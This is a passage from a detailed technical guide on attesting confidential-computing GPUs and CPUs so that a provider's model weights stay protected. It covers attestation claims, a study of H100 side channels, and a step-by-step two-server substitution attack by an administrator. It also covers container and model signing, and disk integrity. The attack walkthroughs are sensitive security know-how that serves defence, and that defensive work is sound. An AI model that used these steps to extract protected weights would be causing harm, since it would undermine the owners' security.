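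The same guide recommends local verification for sites with no internet connection. Yet NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's online manifest and revocation services as required components, so an isolated site also needs a cache. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* presents Trust Outpost as the product for this purpose. According to notes on an IETF wiki, the manifest service sends no caching instructions, so an operator that builds its own cache must decide how long to keep each copy. A longer period makes outages less disruptive but delays detection of revoked certificates.

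NRAS collects the caller's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU, according to its privacy notice. NVIDIA can therefore learn which company uses which GPU and when it starts a model. A local verifier does not fully prevent this, because each OCSP query identifies the certificate being checked, and one of those certificates is unique to the GPU. A provider that sends the queries from its own server at least hides the customer's IP address.

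### What the policy should require

A positive overall result is necessary but leaves some decisions to the policy's author. Using the names in NVIDIA's current claims format, a strict rule would require at least the following:

| Claim | Required value |
|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true |
| measres (comparison with the manifests) | success |
| secboot (secure boot) | true |
| dbgstat (debug facilities) | disabled |
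| eat_nonce | the nonce issued for this request |
| certificate status, for the report and both manifests | valid, with OCSP status "good" |
| hwmodel | a GPU model on the provider's list |
| driver and VBIOS versions | versions on the provider's list |

The last two rows matter because a GPU can pass the manifest comparison with outdated firmware. The verifier fetches the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, so a match shows the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release but not that it is recent. The hardware model also needs its own check because NVIDIA's documentation defines the architecture claim as true for Ampere or Hopper, but confidential mode first appeared with Hopper.

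Minimum VBIOS versions differ between GPU models. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA required version 96.00.D9 or later for single-GPU confidential mode on the H100 and H200, but 96.00.D0.00.06 on the H20 and 96.00.5E.00.02 on the H800. If the provider applied the H100's minimum to every GPU, it would reject H20 and H800 cards that meet their own requirements. The parts of the version are hexadecimal, so a rule that reads them as decimal will fail.

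NVIDIA uses a separate warning claim for a certificate it has suspended rather than permanently revoked. The release rule should refuse release when this warning appears. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends taking a GPU with a revoked certificate out of use and replacing it.

The policy must also ensure that the GPU is in full confidential mode. NVIDIA's development mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption and shared buffers but gives developers access to performance counters, which record how the hardware behaves while it runs a program. An attacker could use these counters to infer what the program is doing. The mode is easy to leave on by mistake because applications run normally in it.

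NVIDIA's list of claims has no field for the GPU's confidential-computing mode. The report does measure configuration, and the debug claim may also reflect development mode, but its definition leaves this unclear. The provider should attest a test GPU with confidential mode off and again in development mode, and confirm that the verifier rejects it both times. The approved guest can also query the mode through its driver and stop if it is wrong. Once the GPU has passed, the host can't silently switch modes while the model runs. According to the patents that Gu and colleagues examined, a new setting takes effect only after a reset, which destroys the session keys.

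### The ready flag

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on GPUs. In confidential mode, Nertney and Mandakolathur write, CUDA programs can run only after attestation has succeeded. In practice, this gate is a flag that software in the guest sets. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, show the command:

`nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

The driver records the new state and allows CUDA work to begin. The published descriptions do not mention the driver or GPU requiring any proof before accepting the command. An approved start-up script would attest the GPU and set the flag only if the check passed. Someone who altered the script could set the flag without attesting the GPU.

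The gate is therefore only as reliable as the guest. The start-up script should be on the measured disk, so that the CPU evidence reveals any change to it. The key broker should also ignore the guest's report that the flag is set and verify the GPU's signed evidence itself. If the guest then skips its own check, CUDA programs can run, but the weights remain encrypted.

If somebody sets the flag back to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load until the virtual machine restarts, according to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025). NVIDIA also recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. Without it, the driver discards the session keys when the GPU becomes idle, and the GPU won't open a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. In the running example, the guest would then have to attest the GPU again and reload all 140 GB.

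### The IBM and Ohio State study

Gu and colleagues presented their work at the 2026 MLSys conference. Besides reconstructing the boot chain and the 44 keys, they tested what a hostile host could see or change. They modified the guest's open-source drivers to log communication with an H100, and replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with their own version to observe cryptographic operations. They also used the hypervisor to dump the shared memory, as an attacker who controlled the host could.

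One test scanned the GPU's 16 MB control-register space in steps of 4 bytes, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did. This drop is a better measure of the GPU firewall's effect than the claim in the conference slides that the firewall hides 99.78% of the control registers. The 99.78% figure is the share of reads that returned zero, and some of those locations may never have held a register. NVIDIA has not published what all the remaining registers do.

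The team then examined six paths for data between the guest and the GPU:

| Data path | Finding |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the System Processor | Encrypted contents, but readable and changeable queue data |
| Memory transfers through the System Processor | Encrypted contents, but timing that reveals large transfers |
| Memory-fault reports | Encrypted contents; a visible pointer shows when a fault occurs |
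| Unified memory, shared between CPU and GPU | Encrypted working commands; exposed queue data in the set-up channel |
| Memory wiping | Signed but readable commands; unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The driver commands had the clearest weakness. The host could find the command queue by scanning memory for an address table whose first entry is the table's own address. The table led to pointers that control which commands the System Processor reads next. The host cannot forge a command without the session key, but the paper argues that the host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or omit genuine commands.

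The team timed 4,394 memory-transfer operations over the life of one guest. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host watching the channel could tell the large transfers from the small ones. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so the signals it sends when it finishes wiping memory are open to tampering. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early, although the team did not report carrying out such an attack.

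None of these experiments recovered model weights or prompts. The researchers conclude that the design protects bulk data but not always the information around it. The last row of the table matters most for the running example, because the inference software sends the weights through CUDA. The researchers saw the CUDA software obtain encryption keys for the copy engines and inferred that it uses those keys to encrypt large transfers. They could not follow the transfers through NVIDIA's closed code, so they found no leak of the weights but could not rule one out.

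The team reported its findings to NVIDIA's product security group, but the paper doesn't mention a reply. It notes that newer drivers have separate keys for memory wiping, where earlier ones reused a key from another channel, but doesn't say whether the disclosure prompted this change. The paper recommends encrypting the queue data and making command timing constant. An attestation policy can't make those fixes, but if NVIDIA releases them, the provider can require the new driver and firmware versions.

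### What the GPU report leaves out

The 64 records describe the GPU's firmware and configuration. They contain no hash of the application, the CUDA programs it launches or the weights in GPU memory. Two servers with the same firmware and settings would therefore pass the same manifest comparison even if one ran the provider's approved model and the other an altered copy. A GPU could also load a different model after attestation without changing any measured value.

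The guest software that loads the model must check the model files before sending them to the GPU, and the provider relies on the CPU evidence to identify that software.

The report also cannot reveal a physical attack on the GPU's memory. Unlike the CPU, the H100 stores data as plaintext in memory chips inside its package and relies on access controls to protect it. NVIDIA considers it impractical to open the package and probe the connections.

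Nor does a valid report show which guest is using the GPU, so the policy needs separate evidence of that.

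## Tying the GPU's evidence to the right virtual machine

The CPU's report has no field identifying a GPU, nor does the GPU's report have one identifying a virtual machine. A policy that checks the two reports separately will therefore accept any pair that pass individually, even if they come from chips in different buildings.

### A substitution with two servers

Suppose the customer in the running example owns two servers. Server A runs the approved guest on a genuine processor, but its GPU is in ordinary mode. Server B has a GPU in full confidential mode with current firmware. An administrator who wants the weights could proceed as follows:

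1. The key broker sends a nonce to the guest on server A.
2. The guest produces a CPU report that contains the nonce and a hash of its public key.
3. The administrator copies the nonce to server B and asks the GPU there for a report.
4. A program on the host sends both reports to the verifier.
5. The verifier finds two valid signatures, two correct nonces and only approved measurements, so the broker encrypts the model key for the guest on server A.
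6. The guest decrypts the 140 GB of weights and loads them into server A's GPU, where the administrator can read them.

Both reports are accurate. The attack succeeds because a program outside the guest assembled the evidence, and because the guest loaded the weights without checking its own GPU. A later section describes an attack in which researchers passed a check with a borrowed GPU report.

A policy can join the two reports in four ways, and it can use more than one of them:

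| Method | What it shows | What it assumes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nonce in both reports | Both chips answered this request | Nobody passes the nonce to another GPU | Available |
| Hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU report | This guest vouched for this GPU report | The guest accepts reports only from its own GPU | Available, in guest software |
| Collection through the guest's own GPU session | The attested GPU holds the keys to the guest's traffic | The measured driver checks who is at the other end | Available |
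| Hardware device assignment | The CPU lets only an accepted device into the guest's private memory | Support in the CPU, GPU, host and guest | Incomplete for NVIDIA GPUs as of mid-2026 |

### Matching nonces and registered devices

If both reports contain the broker's nonce, the chips produced them after the broker sent it. This rules out old reports, but it doesn't rule out server B, because the nonce isn't secret and a GPU will sign a report with any nonce it receives.

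Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers accept this limit in a draft format for attesting whole servers, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026). A security chip on the server signs a digest of each device's evidence, and all the evidence must contain the same fresh nonce. The program that collects the evidence is untrusted and may leave devices out or label them wrongly, so the signature shows that the collected evidence is fresh and unaltered, but not that it is complete. The format also doesn't prove where a device is or stop someone from relaying its messages. To detect a substituted device, the verifier has to compare each device's proven identity with a list of the devices it expects.

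The draft excludes attestation by guests, but the provider can still use a list. When the customer installs the server, the provider can record the identifiers of the processor and the GPU, then release the key only to that pair. Server B's GPU would then fail the check. But if server A had two GPUs, the administrator could give the registered one to a different guest and leave the approved guest with the other, running in ordinary mode.

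### A hash of the GPU report

The guest can tie the reports together more firmly with the 64 bytes of its choice in the CPU report. It collects the GPU report first and then requests a CPU report with this value:

caller-chosen data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ guest's public key ‖ SHA-256(GPU report))

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, so the hash fills the field on both Intel and AMD. The verifier recomputes the hash from the nonce it issued, the key and the GPU report it received. On Azure, the hash, like the nonce, may have to go into the virtual TPM's signed statement instead.

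With this rule, the administrator can no longer add server B's report afterwards, because the hash won't match. The approved guest would have to hash server B's report itself, which it will do only if its software accepts GPU reports from outside. A guest altered to accept them would have a different measurement. The hash's reliability therefore depends on how the guest obtains the GPU report.

### A session that the guest opened itself

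The safest source for the GPU report is the GPU that will receive the weights, because the host can't compute the keys for the encrypted session between the guest and that GPU. If the CPU report shows an approved driver, and the GPU in that session signed the GPU report, only the attested GPU can decrypt what the guest sends.

The second condition needs its own check because the host carries every message between the guest and the GPU. It could send the request for a report to one GPU and the rest of the traffic to another. SPDM, the protocol that sets up the session, lets a device sign its part of the key exchange. The driver can then require that the signature and the report belong to the same device identity. The provider should ask NVIDIA whether the approved driver makes this comparison.

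The host could also forward the entire session to server B. The weights would then arrive encrypted, and server B's GPU would protect them as it would for a local guest. The method identifies the GPU that holds the keys but not its location, which matters mainly if someone can physically attack that GPU.

For the running example, the policy should require the measured guest to collect the GPU report through its own session and put that report's hash in the CPU report. Both reports should contain the broker's nonce. Registering the two devices as well would add little work.

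### Intel's composite request

*Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check both chips in one request. A client program in the guest gets a signed nonce from Intel's service and passes it to the NVIDIA driver, which requests a report from the GPU. The client sends the evidence to Intel, which forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA's service and returns one signed token with NVIDIA's token inside it. The client can also get two separate tokens, but the relying party must then check that they belong together.

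A single token for the CPU and GPU is more convenient, but it doesn't by itself prove that the two are connected. Intel (2026) says the client collects independent evidence from the CPU and the GPU, and the steps it lists don't include putting a hash of the GPU report in the CPU quote. Intel also allows the GPU to be local or remote, as long as the GPU's driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A key broker therefore can't conclude from a composite token that the GPU is attached to the guest's server.

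The link between the GPU's evidence and the virtual machine depends on the client that combines the CPU and GPU reports. The CPU measurements support this link if the approved guest image includes Intel's client and NVIDIA's driver, and the guest gets its GPU reports only through them. If the release rule accepts a composite token without checking those measurements against the provider's own list, the administrator could run a different client that combines reports from two servers.

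Intel has also changed the token's format. The older request put a single GPU's claims directly under one heading, while the newer one accepts up to eight GPUs and gives each its own entry. A rule written for the old layout won't find its claims in a new token, and it should then refuse the key instead of treating the missing claims as passed. The nonce can expire if NVIDIA's service responds slowly, so Intel recommends retries.

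### EnclaveX

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software in the guest's kernel handles attestation. Administrators of Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, can often open a command line inside a confidential guest. If the guest as a whole holds the model key, such an administrator may be able to read it, so EnclaveX gives keys to an individual application instead.

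The guest boots with a custom kernel module that the boot measurements cover. The module calls the GPU driver to attest the GPU, and the system submits the CPU and GPU reports together to an attestation service that runs in its own protected environment. If both pass, the service gives the module a signing key and marks the guest and its GPUs as attested. The module then hashes the application and signs the hash. If the hash matches the user's policy, the service releases the decryption keys to that application. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, which an administrator could otherwise use to read the keys.

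The measured module itself requests the GPU report from the driver, so the design avoids the weakness in the two-server example. It also adds little delay. On a server with an H200 GPU, attesting the CPU and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds.

These tests provide little evidence about security. The test processor was a pre-production model whose root key differed from the one in Intel's library, so the team skipped the library's verification of the CPU quote. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise, and they installed the module's signing key by hand. In normal use, the module would receive that key only after the CPU and GPU had passed attestation. The benchmark therefore timed the steps but did not test whether a failed or substituted report would prevent the module from receiving the key.

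### Hardware device assignment

Device assignment gives a virtual machine direct use of a device. Newer hardware is meant to let the virtual machine give a trusted device access to its private memory, so data no longer have to pass through an encrypted shared buffer. *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation* (2025), a draft format for device evidence, requires the device to prove to the virtual machine its identity and the state of its firmware and configuration.

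The common protocol is TDISP, part of recent versions of the PCI Express standard for connecting devices. The guest has the device lock its configuration, examines a report on the device's interface, and then accepts or rejects the device. AMD's version is SEV-TIO, and Intel's is TDX Connect, which Intel (2023) describes as the CPU side of TDISP 1.0.

The processor would then enforce part of the link that guest software has to provide today. In the two-server example, server A's GPU could not access private memory while in ordinary mode. A remote broker would still need evidence of which device the guest had accepted, so the policy would continue to check the guest's software.

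Removing the shared buffer should also make transfers faster. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% for a small model on the H200 in confidential mode, which they attribute to encrypted transfers between the guest and the GPU. Speed is a weaker reason to remove the buffer on newer hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured an overhead of about 1% to 3% on the B200 with well-configured software that still used such buffers.

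Linux support was incomplete in mid-2026. Kardashevskiy (2026), who submitted changes for AMD processors in February, lists four phases:

1. encryption of the link to the device
2. the procedure for locking and accepting a device
3. secure access to memory
4. device attestation, with certificates and measurements

His changes belonged to the second phase, but a composite policy depends most on the fourth. Xu (2026) submitted changes for Intel in March that covered only link encryption. Tng (2026) was still reviewing one of them on July 4.

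The GPU has to support the protocol too. In June, Schambach and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA did not yet support TDX Connect or AMD's equivalent on its confidential GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential-container design allows hosts with Linux 6.17, according to its *Release Notes*, but Linux developers planned to add even basic link encryption only in version 6.19, according to a message published by LWN, a Linux news site. A provider writing a policy in late 2026 should rely on the measured guest and its GPU session, unless its suppliers confirm that every part of hardware assignment works on the exact server.

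### The "all submodules bound" claim

In the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the attestation result has a section, called a submodule, for the CPU, another for the guest's boot process and one for each GPU. A single optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, indicates whether all of them are "provably bound to each other". Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown".

The draft doesn't explain how a verifier should decide between these values. The wording is the same in the May 2026 revision and the latest one, revision 02, from July. Kostal and colleagues list the claim among those they take from a more general format, but *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), which describes that format, doesn't define the claim. The closest thing it offers is an optional map of which devices report through which others, but the map doesn't prove that the devices are arranged that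 way.

Two verifiers could therefore apply different tests and both issue "true". One might require the CPU report to contain a hash of the GPU report, while the other might accept matching nonces and so approve the substitution with servers A and B. Until the draft specifies a method, the claim's reliability depends on which test the verifier uses, so the provider should get a description of that test from the verifier's operator or perform the comparison itself.

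The format creates two further risks. Under the general format, software ignores claims it doesn't recognise, so a broker built only for that format would ignore this claim. The claim's value is text, and some programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, including the word "false". The release rule must therefore require the claim to be present and to equal the exact text "true".

The overall status can't replace this claim. Fossati and colleagues require that status to be no better than the worst submodule's, so it reflects an unacceptable GPU. But if every submodule passes, the overall status can be positive even when the reports come from different machines.

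The draft's `ear_nvidia_purpose` claim also helps with binding. A GPU can produce reports for management software outside the guest as well as for the guest's driver, and this claim records the context. The policy should require the value for the mode in use, so that a report made for the data centre's inventory can't serve as evidence about a guest. In the draft's sample token, that value is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which refers to the shared-buffer method.

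### Several GPUs in one guest

The running example's weights take up all but about 1 GB of the H200's 141 GB, which leaves too little memory for serving requests. The model fits on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory according to Asad and Grunseid, leaving 43 GB after the weights. Larger models or smaller cards require several GPUs.

In Kostal and colleagues' draft, the broker releases secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. One GPU with outdated firmware would then stop a model that uses eight. This reduces availability, but once the guest holds the model key, its software can send the weights to any attached GPU. A more lenient rule would therefore have to control which parts of the model reach which GPU, and the draft doesn't attempt that.

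The policy must also establish that the evidence covers every GPU. Intel's overall result applies only to the GPUs in the request, so if a guest with eight GPUs submitted seven reports, a positive result would not cover the eighth. The release rule should require the expected number of entries, each with a different device identifier. The guest's measured software should count the attached GPUs and stop if the count differs from the expected number. Intel's C client already returns an error if any GPU is of an unsupported type.

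The host might also attach another GPU after the check. The attestation result applies only to the moment when the evidence was collected, so Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of devices stays fixed and say that the system must block such hot-plugging. The provider can't rely on the host to enforce this rule, because the host controls the virtual hardware. The approved guest should refuse new GPUs, or leave them unused until the whole set has passed the check again.

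### Links between GPUs

When several GPUs run one model, they usually exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In tensor parallelism, for example, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and combines its partial results with the other GPUs' results. Those results depend on the prompts and weights, so the links need protection too.

The protection differs between GPU generations. For the H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one guest. This mode encrypts traffic between the guest and the GPUs, but not between GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). The unencrypted traffic passes through the switches, so a compromised switch could copy it. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs, and the policy should require all twelve devices to pass. NVIDIA supports only this twelve-device arrangement,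 so a provider can't use the mode to split the 140 GB model over two H200s.

On the B200, the hardware encrypts NVLink traffic. In August 2025 NVIDIA limited the B200's confidential mode to one GPU per guest, but its later *Release Notes* list support for several. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s in one TDX guest, which reduced throughput by about 3%, or 1.5% with four GPUs. They measured performance and assumed the links were secure.

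These systems conflict with the draft's trust model. Kostal and colleagues assume that each GPU keeps released secrets to itself and that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink. A model split by tensor parallelism violates this assumption on every request. The draft also defines claims for the CPU, the guest and the GPUs, but none for switches. An attestation result in this format could therefore mark every part it lists as bound but omit the connection that carries the model's intermediate results.

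The assumption causes no difficulty for a single GPU, but with several GPUs the provider has to extend the policy to the links between them, either by requiring evidence from the switches in Protected PCIe mode or by confirming that NVLink encryption is active on Blackwell.

NVIDIA divides rack-scale systems into compute trays, which contain CPUs, GPUs and network devices, and switch trays, which connect the GPUs. A model spread over several compute trays would use GPUs that belong to different guests on different processors. The draft by Kostal and colleagues covers one guest with its GPUs, and Intel's request can cover at most eight GPUs. The provider would need a composite result for each guest, a check that the guests belong to the same deployment, and a rule that withholds the model key from every guest until all have passed.

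## Signing and encrypting container images and model files

The signed reports from the CPU and GPU identify the hardware and the software the guest boots with. The guest often loads the serving program and the weights later, from a registry or disk that the customer controls, so the policy needs another way to identify them.

| Protection | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
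| Signature | Who approved this file? | Whether it is the current version, and who can read it |
| Digest (the file's hash) | Exactly which file is this? | Whether anyone trustworthy approved it, and who can read it |
| Encryption | Who can read this file? | Whether it is the current version, and who approved it |

Suppose the provider in the running example replaces version 1 of its model with version 2 because version 1 sometimes repeats private training data. It encrypts both versions with the same key. An administrator who kept the version 1 file can put it back on the disk, and the guest will decrypt and serve it without an error. Authenticated encryption, which adds a tag that reveals any alteration, doesn't prevent this because the old file still has a valid tag. The administrator could also supply a different, unencrypted model if the loader accepts one.

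If the provider signed the 140 GB of weights but didn't encrypt them, the guest could confirm that they were genuine, but anyone with access to the disk could copy them.

Confidential Containers' *Signed Images* explains that encryption alone gives a container image neither authenticity nor integrity, so the requirement in Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* that images be "signed or encrypted" is too lenient. Model weights need confidentiality, authenticity and integrity. The serving container is often open-source software, so it may not need encryption, but it does need a signature or a pinned digest.

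### Signing an image and pinning its digest

The launch measurement may not identify the serving container, which handles the decrypted weights. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, the company behind the C8s design, gives the example of two workloads on one confidential machine that run different containers but produce the same attestation. If the key broker relied on the launch measurement alone, an administrator could boot the approved guest, start a rogue container in it, and obtain the model key with genuine evidence.

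A container image consists of layers, which are archives of files, together with a configuration file and a manifest that lists the digest of each. The manifest's own digest therefore fixes every byte of the image. With the Confidential Containers software, the provider could sign and pin an image as follows:

1. Build the image, push it to a registry and note its digest.
2. Create a key pair with cosign, a tool from the open-source signing project Sigstore.
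3. Sign the digest with the private key.
4. Store the public key at the key broker, along with a policy file that rejects every image except those from a named registry with a valid signature from this key.
5. Refer to the image by its digest in every deployment file.

Many guides refer to images by tag, a readable name such as "latest" or "1.0.0". GoLinuxCloud's *Sign and Verify Container Images with Cosign* warns that a tag is only a pointer, which somebody can move to a different image. If somebody moved the tag between steps 1 and 3, a provider that signed by tag would sign the wrong image.

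A rule that names one image digest accepts only that image, so the provider has to change the rule for each release. If the rule names a public key instead, it accepts every image ever signed with that key, including old ones.

Someone other than the program's author can sign the image. In a tutorial from Google, one bank writes and operates a program that will process another bank's data. The bank that owns the data audits the code and signs the image. A customer worried about its prompts could similarly require its own signature as well as the provider's.

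### Making the guest refuse everything else

The check has to run inside the guest because the host could skip it. In NVIDIA's profile for confidential containers, the guest pulls the images. The container agent described earlier checks each request from the host against its rules. The example rules in Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* block container creation by default and allow it only for one image, identified by digest. The genpolicy tool can generate such rules from the deployment files, but the project tells users to review its output before production use.

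Contrast, the container product from Edgeless Systems, also fixes the program's command and arguments and rejects unexpected environment variables. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* lists some remaining gaps, which affect how the provider should build its container:

- The host can start containers in any order or leave some out. If a separate container checks the model's signature, the host can omit it, so the serving container should do the check itself.
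- The host can omit environment variables. The provider should therefore never use a variable to turn a protection on.
- The rules don't check the contents of mounted volumes, so the weights need their own integrity check.

Edgeless Systems also warns that anyone with permission to list the cluster's workloads can read the rules. They should not contain passwords.

Even when the image is approved, the host must not be able to run extra commands inside the container. *Chapter 3. Configure*, in Red Hat's guide to confidential containers, describes the default agent rules as permissive and tells users not to rely on them in production. At a minimum, users must block the request that runs a command in a container. Otherwise, the customer's administrator could open a shell in the approved serving container and copy the decrypted weights without changing any digest.

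### How the guest can trust its rules

The host delivers these rules, so a measurement has to cover them. The measurement can be the root hash of the guest's disk or the launch field that holds the hash of initdata, the start-up document. According to Confidential Containers, the broker's release rule can also check the document's verified contents. On platforms with a virtual TPM, the guest's software adds the initdata hash to TPM register 8 after launch, so the policy has to check that register instead of the launch field.

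The guest can also fetch its image policy from the broker. It attests itself, then receives the policy and the public key over a protected connection before pulling the container. This lets the provider change the policy without changing any measurement, but the instruction to fetch and obey the policy must still be measured. An early Red Hat design fixed two settings in the guest image, one that turned on signature checking and one that gave the address of the policy file.

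Both settings need protection. If the administrator could change the address, the guest might fetch a permissive policy from the administrator's own broker and start a rogue container. That container could then request the model key from the provider's broker, and all the launch measurements would match. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) lists the attestation server's details, the image policy and the agent's rules as contents of initdata, so the release rule's check of the initdata hash protects all three.

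### Red Hat's default setting

Image signature verification is off by default in the setup described in Red Hat's 1.12 documentation. To turn it on, users of Red Hat's version of Trustee must add both the public key and a policy file, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*.

Before version 1.11, verification was on by default, and containers failed to start if nobody had created a policy. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. New features and enhancements* says that version reversed the default to improve usability and reduce errors. Red Hat adds in its issue tracker that the old behaviour made the product heavily dependent on the broker.

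The new default makes a missing policy harder to notice because an unsigned container can now run, whereas previously the container failed to start. If the user also keeps the permissive agent rules, the guest restricts neither the images it runs nor the commands inside them. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* directs readers to Red Hat's Trustee for image-signature verification, so a provider that follows this advice still has to enable the check and can then confirm that the guest rejects an unsigned image. A provider that pins the exact digest in measured agent rules does not need signature checking.

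### How C8s admits containers after boot

C8s, the design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, gives each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes schedules together) its own confidential guest by default. Asad and colleagues describe three mechanisms for controlling the containers that arrive in these guests after boot.

A list of allowed digests in the guest's measured settings gives the strongest guarantee, but changing the list changes the measurement. If the settings contain a public key instead, the guest accepts any image signed with the matching private key. C8s uses this method by default on platforms with many customers, since new images can be released without changing the measurement. C8s can also encrypt images, which protects their contents but doesn't prove to a verifier which image is running. The running example has only one serving image, so a list of digests seems the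 best choice.

C8s can also place a whole cluster machine, with all its pods, inside one confidential guest. An enforcer in the guest intercepts every request to start a container and blocks it unless the image's digest is in a signed list. The digests come from a build system that runs in a protected environment and signs a record linking the source code to the finished image.

The cluster operator signs the list of images allowed to run. In the running example, the operator is the customer, who could approve a container that copies the weights. The provider would therefore have to control the list or tie the model key to its own image's digest, which C8s also allows. Confidential AI also checks the program's arguments, so a pod that runs the approved image with different arguments gets the encrypted volume but no key.

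Pods inside one confidential machine share a Linux kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let one pod read another's memory. The provider should therefore not allow unrelated containers in the machine that holds its weights.

### Encrypting the weights under a wrapped key

Providers usually encrypt large files with two keys. A random data key encrypts the files, and a wrapping key held at the broker encrypts the data key:

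encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)
wrapped key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

The provider can ship the wrapped key with the weights because it is useless without the wrapping key. In the running example, the wrapping key is the model key that the broker releases. To replace the wrapping key, the provider only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key, not the 140 GB of weights. But if a thief has learned the data key, the provider has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key.

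Confidential Containers' *Encrypted Images* applies this method to the layers of a container image:

1. The provider generates a random 32-byte key and stores it at the broker under a name such as `kbs:///default/image_key/nginx`.
2. A tool encrypts the layers and attaches a note to each with the key's name, the wrapped data and the wrapping method, AES-256-GCM.
3. The provider pushes the encrypted image to a registry.
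4. The guest starts to pull the image, reads the notes and asks the broker for the named key.
5. After successful attestation, the broker sends the key, and the guest decrypts the layers.

Encryption changes the layers and therefore the image's digest, so the provider should encrypt the image first and then sign the result.

In this scheme, the guest receives the wrapping key and could use it to decrypt anything else wrapped with it, so each version of the model should have its own wrapping key. For delivery, the key's owner normally runs a C8s service that encrypts the wrapping key with the guest's public key, so the C8s broker handles only ciphertext. If the owner can't run this service, C8s has a fallback mode in which the broker briefly holds the plaintext key. An attacker who controlled the broker could then read every key that passed through it.

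The provider could put the weights in image layers, as in NVIDIA's profile, or in a separate encrypted volume. Red Hat's feature request *support encrypted container images* mentions images that contain an AI model, but Red Hat still listed it as unresolved in early 2026. A separate volume seems better for the running example because the provider can update the serving software without changing the 140 GB file. Confidential AI describes such a design.

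### One signature for many model files

A 70-billion-parameter model might have 30 files of weights, plus a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. If the provider signed each file separately, the administrator could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA (2025), explains the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. A manifest lists the hash of every file, and one signature covers the whole manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so the model files don't change. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the format's three layers. A statement contains the hashes, an envelope joins the statement to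 its signature, and a Sigstore bundle encloses both.

The guest checks the signature on the manifest, hashes each file and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It should also refuse any file the manifest doesn't list.

The specification allows ordinary keys, company certificates and "keyless" signing, in which Sigstore issues a certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected signer's identity and login provider. The guest must check both, because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid keyless signature. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format.

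The signed manifest prevents the administrator from mixing files from different versions, but a complete copy of version 1 still passes verification with its own manifest. To require version 2, the provider has to pin the digest of that version's manifest.

The guest also has to hash the same data it loads. If it hashes the files on the host's disk and then reads them again to load the model, the host can return different data the second time. The guest can avoid this by hashing the copy in protected memory, or by checking every block each time it reads one. Hashing 140 GB at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds.

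### Checking blocks as the guest reads them

A hash tree like the one that protects the guest's own disk can also protect the model volume. A 140 GB volume has about 34.2 million 4 KiB blocks, and its tree takes up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the volume. If the host changes a block, the guest gets a read error, as Microsoft describes for container images attached this way. The root hash must come from a source the host can't alter, such as the guest's measured settings or the broker.

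Ordinary disk encryption doesn't detect tampering. Red Hat Developer's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) explains that Linux's dm-crypt has no integrity check by default. The host can therefore corrupt the data undetected, though it can't choose what the altered data will decrypt to. The default cipher works in 16-byte units, so changing one unit scrambles eight weights stored at two bytes each.

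An experimental mode adds authentication tags but may be significantly slower. The host can still restore an old block together with its old tag, and according to Red Hat Developer, Linux currently has no good remedy. A read-only model volume with a hash tree avoids this problem because the root hash matches only one version of each block.

Writable storage for prompts, cached results or logs remains exposed to replay. For temporary data, speakers at the open-source conference FOSDEM described a design in which the host supplies a blank device and the guest encrypts and formats it with integrity checks. If the guest generates a new key each time it starts, blocks from an earlier run are useless to an attacker, but the host can still replay blocks from the current run.

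Data that must survive a restart needs a key that also survives it. A talk at the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2026) proposed storing the disk's passphrase at the key broker and releasing it only after attestation. In October, the developers were still working on the necessary changes to Trustee and two other open-source projects.

### Disk headers the host can alter

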